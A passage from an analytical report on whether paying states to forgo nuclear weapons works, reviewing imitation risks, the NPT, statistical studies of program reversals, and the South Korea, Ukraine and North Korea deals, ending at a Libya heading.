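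In India, for example, Nehru's government redrew regions along linguistic lines in the 1950s, but only for movements that rejected violence. More groups then made similar demands, mostly peacefully. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken her rivals, and armed movements spread across the northeast. A rebel leader there said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups "that show their force."

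If the same holds for nuclear programs, the timing of a payment matters a great deal. Other states would learn to hold back if they saw a state paid for holding back, but to start a secret program if they saw one paid after being caught with such a program. This gives some support to the critics' worry that late deals reward a state for getting close to a bomb.

Walter's theory only partly fits nuclear bargaining. It requires that a government expect more challengers, that the challengers resemble one another, that they can see what earlier ones received, and that they are unsure how firm the government is. Large nuclear concessions are usually public, and uncertainty about a government's firmness is common. The first two conditions fit less well. Few countries could be the next to demand concessions, and an ally that depends on American protection learns little from how Washington treats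 an enemy. A nuclear program also needs years of investment before anyone takes it seriously, whereas rebels can start with rifles.

### Why imitation is expensive

A state that wants to be paid not to build nuclear weapons must first persuade someone that it might build them. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 states that have had nuclear latency, which gives a rough idea of how many could do this quickly. Other states would have to spend money first.

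In the running example, the less capable state, for which the weapon costs 3, would have to spend 2 on the work to raise its price from 0.2 to 0.39 a year. The extra 0.19 a year, starting the next year, is worth only 1.71 today, so the state would lose by starting a program merely to sell it. If it had already built half the plants the weapon requires for civilian reasons, it would have to spend only 0.5 more to demand the higher price, and a program would be worth starting.

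Imitators also risk an attack, but the size of that risk is uncertain. The Kennedy administration seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites and asked the Soviet Union to join in, but Moscow declined, according to the history Benson and Wen review. American analysts judged that an attack would have serious drawbacks and that a Chinese bomb would be a setback the United States could tolerate. A state that studied this case would conclude that a large country can probably build safely. A small country with a powerful enemy nearby would be unwise to count on the same treatment.

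The paying state can add to these costs by combining payment with punishment. If an imitator would lose more from sanctions than it would gain from later payments, it gains nothing by starting, and the threat of sanctions may be enough to deter it. But once a program exists, as in Bas and Coe's account of early deals, both sides may prefer a bargain to a long punishment, unless the paying state is concerned about other states that might demand payment. The paying state can also offer terms that leave the builder worse off than if it had never started, but the builder will accept them only if its alternatives are worse.

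### Paying everyone who holds back

A government can avoid rewarding threats by offering the same benefit to every state that doesn't build weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this with civilian nuclear technology. A member doesn't have to threaten to build weapons to qualify, and it risks losing its claim if it starts a weapons program. By Bormann and Savun's logic, this kind of concession is safer.

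A general offer is also wasteful, because most of the benefit goes to states that would have held back anyway. Suppose 20 countries could build a weapon but only 4 would do so. Paying the 4 an extra 0.19 each costs 0.76 a year, while paying all 20 costs 3.8. A general offer therefore has to be small for each recipient, and a small offer won't satisfy the states that want the bomb most. Civilian technology also makes a weapon easier to build, as Fuhrmann pointed out, so offering it can enable a state to make a credible threat that it could not have made before.

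This leaves the few states that the offer doesn't satisfy. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressured them. Their theory combines two older views of the treaty, one as a bargain that suits nearly everyone and the other as a cartel run by the strongest powers. In their theory, coercion was feasible only because most states complied willingly, which left the superpowers few to coerce. They test this with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

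If the United States alone opposed weapons programs, a potential imitator could seek Moscow's protection or play the two powers against each other for larger concessions. Joint enforcement removes both options. Coe and Vaynman also argue, according to the historian Hal Brands's review in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, that a state is more willing to forgo nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals too. Protection against a rival's bomb may be worth more to the state than any reactor it is offered as a concession.

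The theory's account of why the superpowers began to cooperate is less secure. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that France and China gave their allies after building the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum, doubts that this was decisive. He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could devastate the other. Herzog, in *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, criticises the model for not showing in detail how pressure and incentives varied from state to state. This variation matters here because a treaty that seems to offer every state the same terms may have depended on larger private concessions to reluctant states.

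Analysts also disagree about whether the treaty changed anyone's behaviour. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the sceptics' view that states join because they have little intention of building a bomb, so a long list of members shows only which states didn't want one. Kaplow (2022), in *Compliance*, argues instead that each member complies only so long as others do, and judges what others will do from the treaty's recent record. Members are therefore more likely to cheat after widespread violations than after years with few. He finds support in Japan's deliberations over whether to build a bomb and in statistics on weapons programs by treaty members.

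Kaplow's argument complicates the case against paying violators, because a violation may prompt imitation by frightening other members even if the violator receives nothing for it. A payment that ends the program may calm neighbours more than it tempts them, but if the violator keeps both the money and the program, the payment increases both the fear and the temptation. In another chapter of the same book, *Enforcement*, Kaplow finds that violators are less likely to face serious penalties the more of the treaty's related agreements they have joined. He attributes this to what membership reveals about a state's preferences. But a would-be imitator could conclude that signing more agreements first would reduce its risk of serious penalties if it cheats.

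### Are today's hedgers copying anyone?

Some governments keep the option of building a bomb open, or talk about keeping it open, without starting a weapons program. Analysts call this hedging. If earlier concessions to other states caused hedging, we would expect hedgers to become bolder after such concessions and to ask for similar ones.

Saudi Arabia comes closest to this pattern. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former Saudi intelligence chief, told the BBC that his country would want whatever Iran obtained, including the right to enrich uranium. But Saudi Arabia might have demanded equality with its rival even if Iran had kept its plants without any deal. In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb, which would be a response to Iran's weapon rather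 than to the concessions Iran received.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about its nuclear plans, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. In November 2025 the United States also said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a bomb. Fear of North Korea is enough to explain Yoon's remark, without assuming that earlier concessions to other states encouraged it, although an observer could conclude that South Korea was rewarded for dropping the idea. North Korea had tested six nuclear devices by the time Yoon spoke, and South Koreans had reason to wonder whether the United States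 would risk its own cities to defend Seoul.

Doubts about protection could affect many countries at once. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that states forgo nuclear weapons largely because they feel safe in an order that American power maintains, and that the Trump administration is destroying that order. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, argues that growing rivalry among the United States, China and Russia has eroded the cooperation that once supported the treaty. Either development would encourage hedging even if nobody had ever paid North Korea or Iran.

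The evidence doesn't rule out imitation. A government that planned to sell its restraint would be unlikely to admit it was bluffing, and it would cite a security threat whether or not that was its real reason. But fear of an armed rival and doubts about an ally explain both cases more simply. They also suggest that a state deciding whether to pay should worry more about leaving a rival armed than about encouraging imitators. Leaving North Korea unpaid and armed probably did more to interest South Koreans in a bomb than giving it fuel oil in the 1990s did.

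## What do studies of abandoned nuclear programs show about inducements?

More governments have given up on a nuclear bomb than have built one. If concessions work as the bargaining models predict, they should have played a part in many of these decisions. Researchers have tested this statistically, but they first have to decide what counts as a weapons program and as abandoning one.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 countries that have at least explored a weapons program since the late 1930s. Ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Summaries of the paper differ on how many launched a program, with Harvard's Belfer Center giving 17 and the James Martin Center 16. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so as many as 22 of the 31 gave up at some stage, including at most eight that had launched a program. Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, gives a higher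 figure. She finds that roughly three times as many countries gave up a program or existing weapons as kept an arsenal, which would be about 27.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's 2004 dataset, which many later studies use, distinguishes between exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's 2007 dataset distinguishes only between having a program and having weapons. Ariel Levite, whose 2002 article made nuclear reversal a separate subject of study, includes states that stopped without giving up their nuclear ambitions. If concessions brought about four reversals, for example, they would account for half of all reversals if there were eight, but less than a fifth if there were 22.

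### What came before a retreat

The most detailed comparison of policies is an unpublished working paper, *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021). It examines what states seeking weapons between 1945 and 2012 did in the year after each of ten foreign policies. Older datasets are too coarse for this. They record only that Iran pursued a weapon from 1989 onward, although Iran froze much of its work in 2003 and resumed it in 2005. Petrovics therefore measures a program by its enrichment and reprocessing plants. A state "rolls back" if it closes or shrinks a plant, even if it still wants a bomb.

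The table shows, for six of these policies, how often states rolled back their nuclear programs with and without the policy. The last column gives the number by which each policy multiplies the odds of a roll-back, from a regression that holds the other policies constant. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Policy | Roll-back without it | Roll-back with it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear agreement | 5.1% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
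| Limited defence agreement | 6.3% | 13.7% | 1.8 (may be chance) |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% | 5.9% | 1.0 (may be chance) |
| Sanctions over the nuclear program | 9.1% | 6.3% | 1.3 (may be chance) |
| Explicit military threat | 8.1% | 7.7% | 1.3 (may be chance) |
| Military force | 6.5% | 8.6% | 2.8 |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than coercion or financial aid. A civilian nuclear agreement commits both sides for years and signals to the state pursuing weapons that its partner means no harm, whereas aid gives that state money without making it feel safer. This fits Spaniel's point that payments secure restraint only if they continue. But aid can also be given every year, and Petrovics's comparison doesn't separate repeated aid from single payments.

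The case against coercion is weaker than the paper suggests. Military force has the largest estimated effect on roll-back, but it also nearly doubles the odds that a state will expand its program, so it seems to make change more likely in both directions. Sanctions have no clear effect on either. The data contain only 26 years with an explicit threat, and six of those (23 percent) preceded an expansion.

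A bigger problem is that many of the roll-backs were by established nuclear powers, which closed old plants while keeping their arsenals, and nobody was buying them off. In the paper's tables, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty account for 58 of the 103 years in which any state rolled back, and the United States alone accounts for 19. The percentages in the table rest on 77 roll-backs. Other states had only 45, so at least 32 of the 77 must belong to the five. Several of the five were also leading exporters of civilian nuclear technology, so some of the link between agreements and roll-back may exist only because old nuclear industries sign many contracts and close many plants.

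Petrovics also estimates from these results that a package of security assurances, civilian nuclear help and closer diplomatic ties would have raised the odds of a roll-back by more than 40 percent in Iran in 2005 and by 25 percent in North Korea. These are relative increases. If Iran had started from the sample's average chance of 8 percent a year, the package would have raised it to about 11 percent. Iraq in 1980 would probably have kept expanding its program whichever package it faced.

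Mehta reaches a different conclusion about threats. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Delaying Doomsday*, she thinks a reversal is most likely when the United States offers rewards that let a leader save face and also threatens or imposes punishment if the program continues. She studies every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, distinguishing political, military and economic rewards from economic and military punishments, and finds in panel data that outside inducements help to explain reversals. Her theory, set out in the chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, is that the two sides negotiate under the possibility of military force and that a change of leader can alter how well inducements work.

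The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Petrovics estimates the effect of each policy with the others held constant, while Mehta claims that rewards and threats work together. A regression without terms for combinations of policies can't test that claim. The reviewer, Vivek Thangam, points out weaknesses in Mehta's data. She records sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as an embargo on a whole industry. Fear of attack is also one reason states want the bomb, so a threat that appears to help end a program may have helped start it.

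### The programs that never began

Studies of abandoned programs leave out governments that never started one because of a promise or threat. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission has made sanctions look far less effective than they are. Miller uses a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

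Nicholas Miller argues that laws Congress passed in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions believable. Governments that depended on American trade and protection had a lot to lose, so most of them never began a nuclear program. The governments that still began one were isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Counting only the sanctions that the United States imposed will therefore show mostly failures. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says he set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did in the following decades.

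Dependence matters even after a program has begun. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and gave up its program under American pressure. So Miller's finding that sanctions don't halt existing programs applies mainly to states that start programs despite the threat of sanctions.

Other changes in the same period could explain part of the decline. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald notes that supplier countries began to restrict exports of nuclear equipment in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Coe disputes the book's claim that inducements work less well than sanctions. He expects both to work under similar conditions, because sanctions make pursuing the bomb less attractive and inducements make forgoing it more attractive.

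Coe's argument is sound as theory, but the data record successful payments more fully than successful threats of sanctions. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the sanctions on record are mostly failures. An offer that works has to be paid, while offers a builder turned down may be recorded only in diplomatic cables. Comparing imposed sanctions with completed payments will therefore make payments look more effective, even if both approaches persuade the same number of builders to stop.

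The case for inducements in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation* (Andersson Sundén and Bekaj, 2025) faces this difficulty. The paper objects that politicians turn to sanctions by default, although sanctions often produce no results. Miller would expect this of the sanctions that governments actually impose, but dropping the threat of sanctions might still lead some states that now have no program to start one.

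Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, study starts and reversals together using a multistate model, which estimates the chance that a country moves from one stage to another, including backwards. They find that latency makes a country more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, but also more likely to reverse course, because a country that keeps its skills can restart easily. In Spaniel's theory, rivals keep making concessions because the country could restart. The finding is compatible with that theory, but it doesn't show that anyone made concessions, since a government can also stop without any reward because it knows it can begin again.

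They also find that the nonproliferation regime discourages countries from starting programs but makes those that have started less likely to reverse them. If the regime persuades hesitant governments not to begin, those that begin anyway will be the most determined. The regime could then appear to prolong programs even if it made no government more determined.

### Protection as a concession

Many of the states that never started a nuclear weapons program had an ally that promised to defend them. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that security guarantees reduce the recipient's incentive to build its own weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a 2014 journal issue on nuclear weapons. A guarantee resembles the yearly payments in Spaniel's model because the ally benefits only while the guarantee lasts, and the protector can withdraw it if the ally starts building weapons.

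Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that the United States kept West Germany from acquiring a bomb by threatening to leave it undefended, which worked because West Germany depended so heavily on American forces. On this account, coding the alliance purely as a reward would be misleading, because losing its protection would have been a serious punishment.

Researchers also have trouble saying what a guarantee consists of. In Maddux and Macdonald's review forum, Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise and how much from the American troops stationed there. If it came mostly from the troops, a written promise without them would produce much less restraint. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code how much protection a state enjoyed rather than whether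 it had any, along with the threat it faced and its power relative to its enemies. This is closer to how a government would see its position, but it requires a judgment about every case, and knowing whether a state built the bomb may bias a researcher's judgment of how safe it had felt.

### When the concession is a reactor

The main evidence that a reactor is a dangerous concession is Fuhrmann's finding that civilian nuclear help makes a weapons program more likely. In a 2009 article, he found that the risk is greatest when a country that has received such help later faces a military threat. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, Robert Brown and Kaplow show that the technical cooperation the IAEA offers its members also raises the probability of nuclear proliferation.

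Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, gives two reasons why countries with nuclear energy programs seldom build a bomb. An energy program attracts attention, so other countries are more likely to discover parallel weapons work. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and parts. Governments created much of this vulnerability on purpose. They feared from the start that civilian nuclear energy would spread the bomb, so they set up inspections and penalties that made this less likely. Miller therefore calls the fear partly self-defeating.

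Petrovics also disputes the danger, citing both the link between civilian agreements and roll-back and a 2019 study in which Rebecca Gibbons found that such agreements discourage recipients from starting weapons programs. But the claim that the agreements carry none of the risks of coercion is too strong, because the estimate for expansion is imprecise. It is consistent with anything from a cut of about 30 percent in the odds of expansion to a doubling of those odds.

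Some of this disagreement arises because the studies cover different groups of countries. Fuhrmann asks which countries start programs, while Petrovics studies only countries that already have one. A beginner might learn new skills from a first reactor, while an experienced builder might learn little. The terms of the deal also matter. Power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection are much less useful for a bomb than a reprocessing plant, and a supplier can stop sending fuel. A state that offers nuclear technology as an inducement would do best to keep the builder dependent on regular deliveries, though a wary builder will like that arrangement least.

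### How selection distorts the comparison

Governments offer concessions selectively. Policymakers often dismiss them as a sign of weakness or a reward for bad behaviour, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. If they offer them only after other methods have failed, the countries that receive offers will be the hardest to persuade.

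An invented example shows how much this can mislead. Suppose there are ten easy programs and ten hard ones, and governments pay only in the hard cases. Without payment, eight easy programs and two hard ones would end. Payment raises the number of hard programs that end to four. Paid programs would then end half as often as unpaid ones, even though payment doubled the number of hard programs that ended.

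A researcher who compares the results will find that four in ten paid programs ended, compared with eight in ten unpaid ones. Payment actually doubled the chance that a program would end, but this comparison makes it look as if payment halved that chance.

Now suppose that early deals, such as a security guarantee or a trade agreement, had kept ten other countries from starting a weapons program. A dataset of programs would omit these countries. Including them would raise the success rate for inducements from 40 percent to 70 percent (14 of 20). But some countries without a program never wanted one, and counting their restraint as a success would overstate how well inducements work.

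Inducements can look more effective than they are, because a government that has privately decided to stop its program has an incentive to ask for a reward first. The inducement is then followed by a reversal that would have happened anyway. Petrovics compares each policy with the builder's behaviour one year later, which rules out the simplest confusion of cause and effect, but a government may decide to stop long before it signs anything. As Petrovics acknowledges, the one-year gap also misses the effects of policies that work slowly. Sanctions may be among them.

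Countries also seldom receive inducements alone. Bell (2023) lists the methods the United States has used against the spread of the bomb, including alliances, arms transfers, sanctions, civilian nuclear cooperation, sabotage, threats of preventive war and direct exchanges. A country building a bomb may face several of these in the same year. If every hard case in the example received both an inducement and a threat, the researcher could tell that the combination worked but not which part of it did. Statistical controls help only when enough countries received one without the other.

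### Two reversals that nobody bought

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and given them up. As Scheinman (2021) recounts in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, it dismantled weapons it had developed in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President de Klerk did not publicly admit that the weapons had existed until 1993, after his government had destroyed them, so South Africa did not openly trade them for concessions.

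South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons mainly for regional and domestic reasons. The war in Angola was ending, Cuban troops were leaving, and the Soviet threat that had justified the bomb was fading. De Klerk's government was also preparing to end white rule, and it may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Foreign governments had some influence. Brands thinks American pressure helped keep South Africa from revealing its capability before it decided to give the weapons up. The government also hoped to end its isolation, which was a kind of reward. But Pauly found that earlier South African leaders had expected nuclear concessions to bring no relief from the sanctions over apartheid.

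Sweden stopped much earlier in the process. It studied the bomb seriously after the Second World War and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The governing Social Democrats had been divided over whether to build a bomb, and many officers came to fear that it would use up the money they needed for aircraft and ships. Sweden was not in NATO, but its leaders could reasonably expect some American help against a Soviet attack. In Petrovics's data, this long debate counts as a single year of roll-back because Sweden never finished even a pilot plant.

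Sweden also had a civilian nuclear agreement with the United States, which gave it a cheaper route to nuclear power than building everything at home and may have made it easier to give up the weapons option. But a study that records only whether an agreement was in force would count Sweden as a full success for cooperation and miss the domestic debate.

Domestic politics mattered in South America as well. Scheinman writes that Argentina and Brazil gave up their presumed weapons programs after each had moved from military to civilian rule. The same outside offer might have failed under the generals and looked like a success under the civilians, mainly because the government had changed.

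### How much can we credit to concessions?

The figures on civilian nuclear agreements give a rough upper estimate of how many roll-backs one kind of concession explains. States rolled back in about 49 of the 401 years in which an agreement was in force. At the rate for years without an agreement, they would have rolled back in about 20 of those years. If the agreements caused the entire difference, they would explain 29 of the 77 roll-backs, or 38 percent. That is probably too high, because it attributes to the agreements plant closures in countries that kept their weapons.

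The evidence of an effect is more convincing for guarantees, because the statistics agree with what is known about particular allies. It is still hard to say how many programs guarantees prevented, because we can't know which protected countries would have started one without protection. The evidence on aid is too weak to support a conclusion either way. Petrovics's estimate is consistent with aid cutting the odds of a roll-back by 40% or raising them by 90%.

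More careful methods can't fully make up for the shortage of cases. Scheinman notes that only a handful of countries have developed nuclear weapons, and Bleek's list yields at most 22 that gave up their nuclear programs. Petrovics counts each year separately, but this doesn't add independent cases, which was Coe and Bas's objection to such studies. When ten policies are compared across so few countries, a few unusual ones can determine the result.

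The studies also leave out the most important variable in the bargaining models, which is how large the offer was relative to what the bomb was worth to the builder. Petrovics records whether a country received aid in a given year, but not how the aid compared with the bomb's value or whether the donor had tied it to nuclear restraint. A token offer to a determined government therefore counts the same as a generous offer to a wavering one. When a program continued despite an offer, the data can't show whether the offer was too small or the builder would have refused any offer.

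## How did the deals with South Korea, Ukraine, North Korea and Libya turn out?

South Korea dropped its plans for a bomb in the 1970s and still has American protection. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, which promised to respect its borders and later invaded. North Korea's deal collapsed after eight years, with each side blaming the other, and North Korea then tested a bomb. Libya gave up its program and got the normal relations it wanted, but seven years later Western governments helped overthrow its leader in a civil war.

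### South Korea: protection as the payment

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw about 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 troops there. President Park Chung Hee, whose capital lies about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border, started a secret nuclear weapons program soon afterwards. South Korea had no plant that could make material for a bomb, so it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and discussed buying a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

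The Indian test led American officials to examine such purchases more closely. South Korea wanted American loans for its second power reactor and relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. In 1975 American officials warned Park's government that buying the French plant would put the loans at risk, and then that it would endanger the whole relationship between the two countries. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, also objected.

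South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled the French contract in January 1976. The reactor loans went ahead and the alliance continued. According to a declassified 1978 CIA study, Park suspended the remaining weapons work late in 1976.

President Carter then planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, which would have removed much of what Park had gained from the bargain. Carter shelved the plan in 1979 after opposition from Congress and his own military. South Korean scientists separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The government admitted both experiments in 2004, but no weapons program followed from them.

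Scheinman credits American diplomatic pressure with an outsized role in ending the South Korean program. The timing supports this, since Park cancelled the French contract within months of the warnings. The case also supports Gerzhoy's argument about West Germany, that an ally's protection works partly because the ally can threaten to withdraw it. We can't tell from this case whether threatening the loans alone would have been enough, because Washington put the loans and the alliance at risk together.

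The deal with South Korea has probably lasted because the United States had its own reasons to keep protecting the country. It wanted to deter North Korea whether or not South Korea was considering a bomb, so the deal required little extra from it. Few states that offer concessions to a rival have a separate reason to keep providing them.

### Ukraine: a promise from the likeliest attacker

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads and a few thousand shorter-range ones were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine could not use them because Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might in time have found a way around the codes. But Ukraine had no industry for making or replacing warheads, so keeping a working arsenal would have taken years and a lot of money.

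The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992, but Ukraine's parliament held out for better terms on the rest. Washington and Moscow made clear that Ukraine would get little help and few normal ties while it kept those weapons. Ukraine's economy was collapsing at the time, and its power reactors depended on Russian fuel.

In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on an exchange. Russia would supply Ukraine with reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months and the rest later. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the fuel and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantling. Both sides kept the bargain, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

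Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994, as it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to gain advantages over it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

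The memorandum calls these promises "assurances" because the United States would not promise to defend Ukraine. In the usual terms for nuclear bargains, they amount to a negative security guarantee. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it, and Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The memorandum's promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force are separate from its promise on nuclear weapons, though Russian officials have said it ruled out only nuclear attack. President Putin suggested in March 2014 that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state to which Russia owed nothing. By that reasoning, any change of government could cancel a treaty. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provides for, and Russia refused to take part.

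Russia, a guarantor, broke this deal even though Ukraine had kept it. The United States and Britain are harder to fault under the memorandum's text, since they had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to defend them. Both later went beyond the memorandum by sending Ukraine weapons and imposing sanctions on Russia.

The two parts of the bargain were also designed differently. Fuel and warheads changed hands in stages, so either side could have stopped if the other did. Respect for Ukraine's borders was supposed to last indefinitely, but after 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Spaniel's theory predicts trouble at that point. Keeping the warheads might not have prevented the invasion, though, because Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them despite opposition from both Washington and Moscow.

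### North Korea: two broken promises

North Korea had a small reactor running at Yongbyon, a partly finished reprocessing plant, and two much larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to carry out the eventual deal. In June 1994 the United States was seeking UN sanctions and had considered bombing Yongbyon. Former President Carter then flew to Pyongyang and found Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, willing to freeze the plants.

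The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and eventually dismantle them. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, totaling 2,000 megawatts. It would also supply fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, notes that the deal put off dismantling for at least five years. It also put off an inspection of suspected waste sites, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

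| Promise | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants | At once | The freeze held until December 2002 |
| North Korea works towards a Korea without nuclear weapons | Continuously | It secretly sought enrichment technology |
| North Korea admits inspectors everywhere they ask to go | Once much of the first reactor was in place | The deal collapsed first |
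| Fuel oil | 50,000 tons in 1995, then 500,000 tons a year | Deliveries were irregular and stopped after November 2002 |
| A contract to supply the reactors | April 1995 | The two sides signed it in December 1995 |
| Two reactors | 2003 | Builders poured the foundations in August 2002 and never finished |
| Fewer barriers to trade | January 1995 | Washington lifted a few, then announced more in September 1999 |

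North Korea's fullest account of the American failures is a report that its state news agency, KCNA (2003), published after the deal collapsed. The agency accused the United States of never intending to carry out the deal because Washington expected the North Korean government to fall. Some of the report's complaints are stronger than others.

The complaint about oil is half right. KCNA says Washington never kept to the agreed monthly deliveries of about 40,000 tons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony by the US government's auditors, confirms that shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO was often short of money. It also reports that 1.9 million tons had arrived by the end of July 1999, compared with the roughly 1.84 million tons due by then under the schedule in the table. North Korea had therefore received the oil it was owed, though often at the wrong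 time. The oil had cost about $222 million, or roughly $58 million for a full year's supply.

The complaint about the reactors is much stronger. Workers broke ground in August 1997. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* records that the main construction contract, worth $4.182 billion, took effect only in February 2000, and that excavation for the buildings began in September 2001, so neither reactor could have been ready in 2003. North Korea caused some of the delay. After one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea in September 1996, work stopped until North Korea apologised. KCNA also blames the late reactors for the electricity shortage, but the first reactor wasn't due until 2003, after the deal had collapsed.

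KCNA also accuses Washington of withholding a formal promise not to use nuclear weapons. In January 2002 President Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and that March the press reported that American nuclear plans included it as a possible target. A promise of safety was one of the concessions in the deal, so these events reduced what North Korea could expect to gain from complying.

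The American case rests on uranium enrichment, which the freeze at Yongbyon didn't cover. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that the United States knew of a secret enrichment program. The American delegation said the North Koreans admitted to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea later called this a fabrication and said it had claimed only that it was entitled to nuclear weapons if Washington violated the agreement.

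In a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea declared that North Korea's uranium enrichment broke the Agreed Framework and three other commitments. Their legal argument was the stronger one. The Agreed Framework doesn't mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that forbids enrichment plants. Later evidence also supports the charge. Pakistan's President Musharraf wrote in 2006 that the nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had given North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges.

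However, the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* says North Korea had only a fledgling centrifuge program in 2002 and probably no highly enriched uranium. It faults the Bush administration for ending the agreement rather than trying to correct the deficiencies.

KEDO announced on 14 November 2002 that it would stop the oil shipments. A month later North Korea said it was ending the freeze, and it expelled the inspectors by the end of December. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and later said it had extracted plutonium from its stored reactor fuel. KEDO abandoned the reactors on 31 May 2006, and North Korea tested its first bomb that October.

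How much the freeze prevented depends on what North Korea had before the freeze began. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six by 2008 and enough for about 45 by 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that American intelligence believed North Korea had probably already made at least one. The deal had postponed the inspection that might have settled the question. On either estimate, North Korea acquired most of its arsenal after the deal collapsed.

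The documents therefore show that both sides failed, the United States by falling far behind on the reactors and North Korea by secretly working on a second route to the bomb. They don't show which failure caused the other. North Korea may have turned to enrichment because it stopped believing the reactors would be built, or it may have meant to keep a second route from the start.

The deal's end revealed a weakness in its design. In the bargaining models, the threat to stop paying deters cheating. Here, stopping the oil shipments punished North Korea for a slow uranium program but freed it to restart a plutonium program that could produce bombs much sooner. Continuing to pay would have rewarded a violation, but Washington could have halted work on the promised reactors, kept the oil flowing and demanded inspections of the enrichment program. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have accepted,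 but trying would have been cheap, at about $58 million a year.

### Libya: a deal that both sides carried out

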